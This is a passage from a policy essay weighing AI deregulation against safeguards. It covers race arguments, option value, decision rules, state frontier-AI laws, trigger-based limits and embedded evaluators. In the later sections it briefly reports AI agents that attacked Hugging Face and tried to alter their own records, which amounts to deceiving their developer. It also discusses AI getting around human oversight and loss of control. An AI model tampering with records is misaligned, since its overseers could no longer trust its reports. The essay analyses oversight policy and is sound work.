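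Uncertainty about what AI will do is also a reason to gather information about it. The duty to report safety tests, which Trump ended in January 2025, did not keep any product off the market. Without it, officials have less of the experience that Ball says good standards come from. Uncertainty is therefore a fair reason to oppose detailed rules about how to build AI, but a poor reason to repeal reporting duties.

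Timing matters, but not by itself. Ball expects standards to develop over a decade or more, perhaps after superintelligence exists. Tegmark replies that this gradual approach worked for fire and cars but can't work for a technology where even one mistake is too many. He says his worry is the same whether superintelligence is three years away or ten. Waiting is reasonable if harms start small and leave time to respond. A slow timeline makes that more likely, but an attack with a new virus could be the first serious harm even if AI were improving slowly.

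### If a rival may get there first

The race argument has the most influence on official policy, and it needs the most premises:

1. Superintelligence is near, and a rival such as China may build it first.
2. Whoever builds it first will keep the lead.
3. Safeguards slow a country down enough to cost it that lead.
4. Being first protects a country more than the safeguards would.
5. So the safeguards must go.

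Sacks used the part about safeguards and China to defend Trump's repeal of Biden's order. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he posted that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China obviously wouldn't. But as Abiri points out, China had had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. The Chinese government did remove a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, so it too may have loosened regulation to help its companies compete.

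Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether it would deliver the national security that its supporters promise, which means testing steps 2, 3 and 4.

On step 2, he finds that leads in AI disappear within months. On a public site where people compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Followers can catch up cheaply because training costs fall, companies publish models that others can copy, and researchers take what they know to new jobs.

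Supporters of the race argument reply that export controls on chips and the cost of data centres will preserve a lead. Abiri answers that DeepSeek built a strong model with the chips still available to it under the controls, though his figures end in early 2025. A better reply is that past leads may be a poor guide once AI does the research. At today's pace of improvement, a six-month lead means software about 2.5 times as good. Chan and colleagues' estimates imply a growth curve on which the same lead would mean software almost 40 times as good by the time full automation has made the leader's progress ten times as fast.

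So step 2 could hold in an intelligence explosion, though Sacks said in August 2025 that something like this was not happening. Even in an explosion, it would hold only if the rival couldn't steal the model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals a model from an American company, which wipes out much of the lead overnight.

On step 3, Abiri collects cases in which regulation made things faster. Britain's financial regulator lets selected companies test new products under supervision, and those companies obtained authorisation 40 percent sooner than usual. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines.

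These cases show less than he claims. Both compare a quick regulator with a slow one, but the race argument is about having no regulator. The British regulator chose which firms took part, so those firms may have been better prepared from the start. He presents a survey as early evidence on AI rules, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm: the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks suffered most.

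The closest case is Baidu's, and it counts against him, since six months is a long time in this industry. How much a six-month delay matters again depends on step 2. A country loses little by waiting if rivals catch up within months anyway, but it loses a great deal on the explosive curve. Even on that curve, step 3 counts less against a duty to disclose test results than against an assessment that holds back a release, because disclosure would take much less time.

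There are serious arguments for step 4. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, a democracy that cares about safety may be a better owner than a dictatorship. Researchers may also need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Abiri replies that a country can build a model first and still fail to keep it to itself. Meta, for example, lost control of its LLaMA model when it leaked in 2023. An AI system that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. On research, he points to the biologists who paused some work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed on levels of containment. Their research then continued for decades without any documented harm to public health. The example is encouraging, but those biologists weren't working for rival powers that each feared the other would win.

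Leaks and fast imitation are also a problem for Abiri's remedy. If models spread too easily for any country to keep a lead, a country can't keep dangerous models from terrorists merely by regulating its own companies. Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to argue against licences and other attempts to limit who has powerful AI. Abiri wants international agreements and cites the treaty that bans chemical weapons. That treaty binds nearly every state and has inspectors, so it can't show that a country gains by restraining only itself.

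Some safeguards would help a country win the race. A rule that made companies guard their models against theft would slow them a little, but it would also deny the rival its easiest way to catch up. Anyone who believes steps 1 and 2 should want that rule. The race argument is strongest against rules that delay a country's own models without making them safer or harder to steal. Supporters of deregulation would have to show that a given rule is one of these.

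It is also unclear what losing the race to China would mean. Even Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, said in the debate, "I don't really even know what losing the AI race to China means." He would consider Chinese technological dominance bad, but not his nightmare. Tegmark thinks people confuse two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military strength by building AI tools they can control. In the other, which he calls a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that no one can control. He expects China's leaders to stay out of the second race because they would lose power too. That is plausible, but both races require the same chips, researchers and, so far, models, so a government can't easily join one and avoid the other.

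### If it is here, why not ban it?

The same beliefs about timing also appear in arguments for much stronger government action:

1. Superintelligence is here or very near.
2. It could kill people on a vast scale or take power from them for good.
3. Only a ban or emergency powers can prevent this.
4. So governments must impose them now.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. In the debate, Tegmark mostly defended a milder proposal, an agency for AI like the one that approves American drugs. The law would list outcomes that society won't accept, and companies would have to show independent experts that their most powerful systems wouldn't produce them. This way, the law wouldn't need to define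 superintelligence. He compared this with nuclear power, where a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is low enough before it starts building.

Ball thinks the comparison fails because AI is so general. An agency that approved AI models would attract everyone whose business or job AI threatened, and they would use it to block models that were good for most people. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted only on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support that law, but it wouldn't worry him much. He worries more about an agency that also considers jobs and the economy. He added that a ban with an exception for approved researchers would give them a monopoly on the most powerful technology there is.

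Tegmark agreed that such decisions could become very political. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the government. So he and Ball disagree largely about whether Congress could keep the requirement that narrow and whether anyone could make such a case. Ball doubts that people can prove a negative, and points out that aircraft makers show that particular parts meet particular standards, not that the plane will never crash. He would welcome a similar test for AI, and thinks companies would probably run it without a law.

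The debate's host, Liron Shapira, thinks the whole disagreement comes from the odds each man gives for catastrophe. Ball said 0.01 percent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark said more than 90 percent if companies can legally release superintelligence without prior approval. He based this partly on a calculation with his students, in which a popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That calculation is evidence about one method, and it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or whether a better method will exist by then. The odds also can't explain the whole disagreement, because someone could accept Tegmark's number and still believe, as Ball does, that an approval agency could make AI less safe.

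If superintelligence has already arrived, as Musk claims, Tegmark's proposed ban would be harder to defend, because a ban on building something doesn't help once it exists. Tegmark says it will be too late to regulate after a superintelligence has taken over. If one existed but hadn't taken over, governments would have to find every copy and switch it off, which would take far more force than stopping a few companies from training new models. Tegmark's proposal therefore makes most sense if superintelligence is near but hasn't arrived.

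The belief that superintelligence is near is also not enough to justify emergency powers. O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that this belief could push the United States towards extreme measures to keep chips from China, with costs that the benefits might not justify. In *AI 2027*, American officials consider seizing the data centres of companies that have fallen behind, and even attacking Chinese ones. Whether such actions would make anyone safer depends on who ends up in charge of the AI and whether the other side strikes back.

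Narayanan and Kapoor object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out precautions against almost any disputed danger, including ones that later proved real. The objection is stronger against seizing a company's data centres than against asking the company what its models can do. The officials in the scenario would rely on the same 1950 law that Biden used to require such reports, and having the reports would give them some idea of what they were seizing.

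## What is lost if the assumption behind deregulation is wrong?

Removing binding AI safeguards, such as reporting duties, outside tests and limits on release, is harmless only if nothing goes badly wrong before someone restores them. Anyone who removes them because superintelligence seems far off or the dangers seem exaggerated is assuming that nothing will. That assumption could be wrong, but so could the opposite one, that catastrophe is close enough to justify strict rules now.

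| | Keep or add safeguards | Remove safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion is under way | Cures and growth come later, a rival without such rules may pull ahead, and officials gain power over the technology | People may lose control of AI, attacks may outpace defences, and whoever has the leading AI may escape every check |
| An explosion is years off | Companies pay to comply, large firms gain on small ones, and outdated rules may still apply when the explosion starts | Officials learn little about overseeing AI and everyday harms continue, but there is time to rebuild |
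| An explosion never comes | The same compliance costs, with no AI takeover to avert | Everyday harms continue, along with hacking, fraud and help for weapon-makers |

Safeguards do the most harm in an intelligence explosion, which is also when they are most useful. An explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, as Chan and colleagues point out, so even a short delay could be deadly. About 9.7 million people died of cancer in 2022. If AI led to treatments that saved a tenth as many people each year, a three-month delay would mean about 240,000 more deaths.

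A three-month delay is plausible. In the growth model that Li and colleagues use, diverting a fixed tenth of automated research to safety postpones the mathematical singularity by 16 percent, or a little under three months out of 17. The model leaves out clinical trials and factories, which would hold up new medicines whatever the rules on AI were, so some of the delay might not make those medicines arrive any later.

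The other large drawback of safeguards is political. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. During an intelligence explosion, that company and its patrons might gain a lead that nobody could ever challenge. Without rules, a company could also gain such a lead by itself. Checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think everyone else, and a rival country that foresaw such a lead might attack first.

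Chan and colleagues also explain why threats could outpace defences. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

Removing safeguards does harm even if an intelligence explosion never comes. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen hacking and mass disinformation first, and later to spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons. These harms don't require superintelligence, and a rule aimed only at a runaway AI would not prevent them, though companies would still pay to comply with it.

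### Keeping the choice open

Economists have studied irreversible decisions of this kind since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry published *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who treat the average outcome as certain make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

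The reason is that the average leaves out what they could learn by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that someone could clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genes, preserving it is worth 320. If not, preserving it is worth 60, and clearing it after waiting is worth 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200.

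1. Preserving it for good is worth (320 + 60) / 2 = 190 on average.
2. Clearing it now is worth 200, so a simple comparison favours clearing.
3. Waiting lets the owner preserve the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230.
4. Waiting is therefore the best choice, by 30 over the next best.

That 30 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists only if the owner will learn more about what is in the forest while waiting.

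Both sides of the debate over deregulation can appeal to option value, so the argument depends on which mistake is harder to correct. Opponents can compare removing safeguards to clearing the forest, while supporters can say that governments should wait before creating a new agency because it would be hard to abolish. The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily reverse the warming.

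*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which helps in assessing AI rules. A death while waiting for a cure is a large and permanent loss, but the delay doesn't stop a government from relaxing its rules the following year. People could no longer change course at all if they lost control of AI, or if officials used AI rules to make themselves impossible to remove. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason not to remove safeguards that help people keep control, and equally a reason to oppose safeguards that give officials unchecked power. It also favours reporting duties, because they produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

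Option value may still be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, the comparable questions are how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it safeguards would prevent.

### How unlikely must the harm be?

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose safeguards cost 1, a bad outcome without them costs 100, and they avert 30 percent of that loss. They then save 30 if the bad outcome would otherwise happen and nothing if it wouldn't. Removing them pays, on average, if

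chance of the bad outcome < cost / (share averted × loss) = 1 / (0.3 × 100) = 3.3%

| Case | Cost | Loss | Share averted | Removal pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 30% | 3.3% |
| Cheap safeguards | 0.1 | 100 | 30% | 0.33% |
| Expensive safeguards | 10 | 100 | 30% | 33% |
| Smaller loss | 1 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Much larger loss | 1 | 10,000 | 30% | 0.033% |
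| Weak safeguards | 1 | 100 | 3% | 33% |
| Strong safeguards | 1 | 100 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Useless safeguards | 1 | 100 | 0% | Any level |

Suppose the bad outcome can happen only in an intelligence explosion, and that an unguarded explosion would end badly one time in five. A belief about timing affects only the chance of an explosion, not the chance that it ends badly. Removing the rules is justified only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 3.3 percent, which means an explosion must be less than 17 percent likely. Someone would therefore have to be at least 83 percent sure that no explosion will come while the rules would apply, or 93 percent sure if half of unguarded explosions ended badly.

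In their debate, Dean Ball put the odds of catastrophe far below 3.3 percent, and Max Tegmark put them far above it. At Ball's 0.01 percent, even perfect safeguards would save, on average, only a hundredth of what they cost. At 90 percent, the low end of Tegmark's estimate, safeguards would cover their cost by averting just over 1 percent of the loss. These two figures differ by a factor of 9,000, and people seldom disagree by that much about what safeguards cost or how well they work.

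The size of the loss could make up for even that difference. If delay from safeguards led to 240,000 deaths, and the bad outcome killed all 8 billion people, the second loss would be about 33,000 times the first. If safeguards averted 30 percent of that larger loss, the probability of extinction needed to justify them would fall to 0.01 percent, the same as Ball's number. The 240,000 rests on an invented assumption about cancer, so the match is a coincidence. The calculation does show that someone who considers extinction possible can't dismiss safeguards just by calling it very unlikely.

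Whether the safeguards work matters more for people whose estimates lie between these extremes. At a 10 percent chance of disaster, safeguards that cost 1 are worthwhile only if they avert at least 10 percent of the loss. A rule could also increase the expected loss, as Ball fears an agency that approves AI models would. If he is right, removing the rule is better whatever the chance of disaster.

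### Can governments rebuild the rules in time?

The calculation treats the decision as final, but a government could repeal its safeguards as an experiment and restore them if danger appeared. This would work if the government could detect the danger and rebuild the rules before the harm happened.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). To preserve control, he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that let people correct mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

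*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it less crippling than it sounds. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, but regulation did catch up, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the technology was new. For nuclear power and airlines, where rare accidents were harder to foresee, engineers built in several layers of protection, and there were few enough operators to watch closely.

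AI shares only some of these advantages. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, which makes them easier to supervise than millions of drivers. But according to the article, risks are hardest to manage when they arise in new ways or come from broad, poorly defined capabilities, and AI has both problems. The article's optimism about letting regulation lag also depends on there being no sudden collapses or irreversible changes. An intelligence explosion might bring either. It could also shorten the time between "too early to know" and "too late to act" from decades to months.

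Real rules take the following times to come into force.

| Rule | Start | Takes effect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first bans | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act: fines for developers of general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act: duties for hiring and credit systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
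| New York's RAISE Act | Passage by the legislature, June 2025 | January 2027 | Nearly 19 months |
| Biden's order: reporting duty | Signature, October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |

In the detection example, an ideal observer who recognises the acceleration has on average between about eight days and ten months left, depending on the size of each improvement. Even ten months is too short for a law like the RAISE Act, which needed more than a year to take effect after the governor signed it in December 2025. The European Union's first AI bans took more than twice as long as the model's average run when each improvement is 10 percent or smaller.

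Only an order like Biden's would be quick enough, and only if progress came in small steps. If each improvement is 10 percent, Li and colleagues give a 95 percent chance that at least 4.4 months remain, enough for an order that takes three months. If each improvement doubles AI's quality, they give a 95 percent chance that less than 2.8 months remain, which is not enough.

Li and colleagues also calculate when a slower response would have to begin, again assuming that each improvement doubles AI's quality. If a measure takes twelve months and should be ready in time with 95 percent confidence, governments would have to start it while the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months away. In the model, the next doubling is 4.5 months away on the first day, so it is already too late to start.

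These comparisons are illustrations too. Time in the model starts when AI does all the research, which hasn't happened yet, so governments also have whatever time is left before then. But the model ends when AI becomes infinitely good, and serious harm could come much earlier. Real observers would also notice the acceleration later than the model's ideal observer would.

Legislatures can act faster in an emergency. The United States enacted the Patriot Act, a broad surveillance law, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But everyone had seen those attacks, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company with no public sign. Laws written in a hurry can also last longer than planned. Congress gave several of the act's powers an expiry date and then renewed some of them until 2020.

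How easily deregulation can be reversed depends on how the government does it. A president could restore Biden's reporting duty by signing another order, if the legal authority for it still exists. The European Union's postponement ends automatically in 2027, although that may be too late. The failed ten-year moratorium on state laws would have been much harder to undo, because Congress would have had to pass a new law before any state could start writing its own.

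### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions are the opposite of permissionless innovation, because they require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe before using it.

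The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, including precaution itself, so a principle that forbids any risky step forbids both regulating and doing nothing. People overlook this because they notice some dangers more than others.

Nuclear power is a good example of how precaution can lead to deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the deaths from Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, at about 35 soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If fear of reactors kept any of those power stations running, it contributed to those deaths. A rule that kept a safe medical AI off the market could also lead to deaths, and nobody would know which patients the AI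 would have saved.

Sunstein's criticism shows that safeguards need justification, but not that they aren't worthwhile. He argues that people should count the risks on both sides, as the threshold calculation does. But that calculation needs a probability, and there may be no sound way to choose one for a new kind of catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein defended a narrower form of precaution for such cases. If officials can't assign probabilities and one option could end in catastrophe, they may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided they don't give up too much by doing so.

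An uncontrolled intelligence explosion fits the first part of that description fairly well. Estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, and there are no past explosions to check them against. Whether the burden is bearable depends on the safeguard. Requiring companies to report their safety tests is a small burden. A worldwide halt to AI research might delay medical treatments for decades, and enforcing it could require a government so powerful that it would itself be a catastrophe. Sunstein's narrower principle therefore supports moderate safeguards much better than emergency powers.

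If people judge policies only by their worst cases, anyone with a frightening enough story can dictate policy, however unlikely the story is. The choice also depends on which worst cases people consider, because someone who thinks only of runaway AI will always choose more control and someone who thinks only of tyranny will always choose less.

### When methods of deciding disagree

The choice of method can matter as much as the facts. Suppose a government can choose between full safeguards, light safeguards and none, and there are three possible futures. In one, AI causes the bad outcome unless something prevents it. In another, the safeguards backfire because officials use them to favour one company and entrench themselves. In the third, neither happens. To use invented numbers, full safeguards cost 1 and avert 30 percent of the harm, as before, while light ones cost 0.1 and avert 10 percent.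 Officials also can't abuse light safeguards as badly.

| Policy | Loss if AI goes wrong | Loss if the rules backfire | Loss if neither happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | 71 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Light safeguards | 90.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 19.1 |
| No safeguards | 100 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss under the best policy for that future. For example, if AI goes wrong, a government with no safeguards loses 100, while the best policy would have lost 71, so the regret is 29.

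**Expected value** weights each loss by its probability. If AI has a 0.5 percent chance of going wrong and the rules have a 0.5 percent chance of backfiring, the average losses are about 1.6 with full safeguards, 0.57 with light ones and 0.5 with none, so removing the safeguards is slightly better than keeping light ones. If the chance that AI goes wrong rises to 5 percent, light safeguards have the lowest average loss, and at 10 percent full ones do. This is the best method for anyone who trusts the probabilities, but it can't help people who have no idea what they are.

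**Maximin**, the rule that Sunstein defends for some catastrophes, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, whatever the probabilities. That option is full safeguards, with a worst-case loss of 71, compared with 90.1 and 100 for the other two.

**Minimax regret** also ignores probabilities, but it chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is light safeguards. The result depends on which futures people include. Without the future in which the rules backfire, the largest regret from full safeguards would be only 1, and the method would choose them by a wide margin. Including an unlikely scenario about abuse of power is therefore enough to change the recommendation, just as an unlikely scenario about runaway AI can determine the choice under maximin.

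Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed **robust decision-making**, a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well under many assumptions. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find the ones where it fails, and try to improve it. If the government will accept a regret of up to 10, each of the three policies fails in one future. Light safeguards and no safeguards fail if AI goes wrong, and full safeguards fail if officials abuse them.

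The analysts would try to fix the full safeguards, for example by letting courts overturn a decision that favours one company, rather than choose the least bad of the three options. If this cut the loss from abuse from 50 to 10, full safeguards would be acceptable in every future, and minimax regret would favour them too. Expected value would still favour removing the safeguards if the chance that AI goes wrong is only 0.5 percent. Someone with good reason to trust that number could still support removal, but they would need much better evidence for it than anyone has produced so far.

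## Which rules make sense whether or not it has begun?

Some AI rules would be useful whether an intelligence explosion has begun, is still to come, or never comes. People who disagree about the date or the odds could still agree on those rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies in roughly this way, because they think nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

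Even a useful rule costs something, though, and that cost is hardest to justify if AI proves ordinary.

| Proposal | If an explosion has begun | If it is still to come | If it never comes | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automated AI research | Show how fast it is going | Give some warning | Paperwork, but also proof that nothing happened | Companies with secrets to protect |
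| Yearly independent audits | Show whether companies keep their promises | Train auditors in time | Fees, and some better-run companies | Technology trade groups |
| Limits that a trigger switches on | Useful only if already law | Ready when needed | Little beyond the measuring, unless there are false alarms | People who fear false alarms or abuse |
| Evaluators inside companies | See unreleased models | Learn what normal looks like | Salaries, and a risk of leaks | Companies with secrets to protect |
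| Better defences against hacking and disease | Help, but may come too late | Help | Help just as much | Few, but someone has to pay |
| Powerful models that anyone can download | Nobody can take them back | May make control harder | More competition and cheaper AI | People who fear runaway AI |

### Seeing inside the companies

Governments mostly learn about a new model when a company releases it. An intelligence explosion would start earlier, with models that a company uses for its own research, so Chan and colleagues want governments to look there first. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would include figures on automation and pace. They would also cover how companies supervise the AI systems that do their research, including how companies decide to give a system a wider role, where it influences important research decisions, and which incidents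 have involved it.

If AI proves ordinary, the reports would waste little effort, because Anthropic and OpenAI already track many of the figures. The reports might also settle part of the argument, since five years of flat figures from every leading company would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than any they have now.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before a company's own staff use them. This would be a heavier burden, since researchers would have to keep working with an older model during the tests. They think stricter duties make most sense for companies whose systems lead in automated AI research or exceed some level of ability, though policymakers would still have to choose that level.

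Other preparations have to start early because progress in an explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking. Governments could write emergency plans for a loss of control, run war games of an explosion, and arrange with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. They could also develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement to slow down. Some of these preparations would be useful even if AI is ordinary. For example, a plan for dealing with AI agents that break into another company's computers would have been useful in July 2026. But tools for checking an agreement to slow down would be wasted if there were never a need for one.

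*Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building up governments' capacity now. One of its assumptions is that AI at least as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years. That is a much weaker claim than saying superintelligent AI has already arrived, but someone who is sure that AI will stay ordinary would still reject it.

### What three states already require

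Some states have kept passing AI laws despite federal attempts to block them (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), so the laws may work as a national standard.

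| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months | Regularly |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Companies must identify themselves to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
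| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

WTOP News reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds no audit requirement in New York's.

All three laws cover AI that a company uses only internally, but they require less disclosure about it. When a company makes a model available to others, it has to publish a report on the model's risks. For a model it uses only internally, it sends summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state, and its published safety framework has to explain how it manages those risks.

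Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found several gaps in the California and New York laws. Companies must say how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" within the company, but neither law defines the word. Officials receive summaries instead of test results and have no independent way to check them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either cover automated AI research poorly or don't specify which figures to report. A company whose models had started to improve twice as fast might not have to report it, unless it considered the speed-up part of a catastrophic risk.

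The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a model or having it stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured. A foreign government could therefore steal a model without creating a duty to report it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. Their attempt to alter records might count as deceiving their developer, but the law excludes deception during tests designed to produce it and requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way.

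Illinois's audits could close part of this gap. From 2028, outside auditors will check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, which must cover internal use and the risk that a model gets around human oversight (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). But each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor can find that it broke its commitments without necessarily being able to find that the commitments were too weak.

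European law is less explicit about internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act could cover an AI system that a company uses internally, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper point out that even then, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety process. The detailed report on a model is due only when the company puts it on the market.

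### Rules that wait for a signal

A trigger-based rule is one that lawmakers write in advance but that takes effect only when a stated measurement or event occurs. Ord lists some restrictions that could work this way, including a speed limit on how much AI may improve each month and pauses when it reaches certain levels of ability. The following rule is invented, but its requirements come from Chan and colleagues' proposals:

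1. **Indicator:** every three months, outside evaluators score each leading company's best model, released or not. They compare its recent rate of improvement with the average for an earlier period.
2. **Threshold:** the rate has at least doubled in two measurements in a row.
3. **Action:** the company may not give AI a larger role in its research until evaluators confirm that it can monitor what the AI does.
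4. **End:** the restriction lapses after a year unless the threshold is still met.

People can support this rule whether they expect an intelligence explosion soon or not at all. It should require little more than measuring if no explosion comes, and a law would already be in place if one comes soon. New York waited more than a year and a half for its law, the RAISE Act.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold speed-up with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, shows how hard step 2 would be to apply. The threshold wouldn't be met if the rule used the best estimate, but it would be if the company had to show that its pace hadn't doubled, because the interval includes 2. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the threshold. A sensible rule would let weak evidence trigger light duties, such as extra reports, and require stronger evidence before stopping any research.

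Repeated measurements also produce false alarms. If each quarterly measurement has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a doubling, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 64 percent. Requiring two in a row to show a doubling reduces this to about 4 percent if the errors are independent. But the second measurement takes another three months, and on the smooth growth curve that follows from Chan and colleagues' estimates, the pace would rise from double to almost triple in that time.

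Companies could also game the indicator by keeping their best model out of the tests or choosing an index that makes progress look slower. Kwon and Casper describe a subtler problem. If a company assesses a model in January and then changes it a little every day, its abilities may be very different by March, yet the company can call each change too small to report. The AI might also distort the figures, given that the agents in July tried to alter their own records.

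Companies can most easily avoid a trigger when they set it themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with their own frameworks. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic has already withdrawn a trigger of its own, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

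A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company stops and the others continue, the leading models may end up with less careful owners and the world may be no safer. But competition is likely to be fiercest when models become dangerous, so a pledge that depends on a comfortable lead may fail at that point. Anthropic still publishes thresholds for automated research, but it judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and Ajeya Cotra of METR already thinks it has.

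A law could solve the problem of rivals within one country because it would bind them all. It wouldn't bind companies abroad, so tools for checking compliance with international agreements might be worth developing, even though they could turn out to be a waste.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Other industries already have something similar. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations, and Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Chan and colleagues also cite the office that supervises national banks as an example.

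METR's study of unreleased models strengthened the argument for such access that autumn by revealing a speed-up that Naam hadn't found in public data. But the study doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its pledge, because it took eleven weeks and appeared in early November, so it must have begun by August, before Amodei's essay. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also published their investigation of OpenAI's agents before the essay, in August. The White House Accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed later in September, lets each company choose its own auditor.

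A company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave, or it can redact their findings, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. A law could still protect trade secrets by letting evaluators give their complete findings to officials and a shorter version to the public. SB 53 already requires companies that redact their published documents to describe what they removed and why, as far as they can, and to keep the originals for five years.

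If AI turns out to be ordinary, embedded evaluators would still cost money, and each one could leak a company's secrets. They might also grow too friendly with the staff they work beside, or avoid criticising the company for fear of losing access. These are good reasons to rotate evaluators and to have someone other than the company pay them.

### Defences outside the companies

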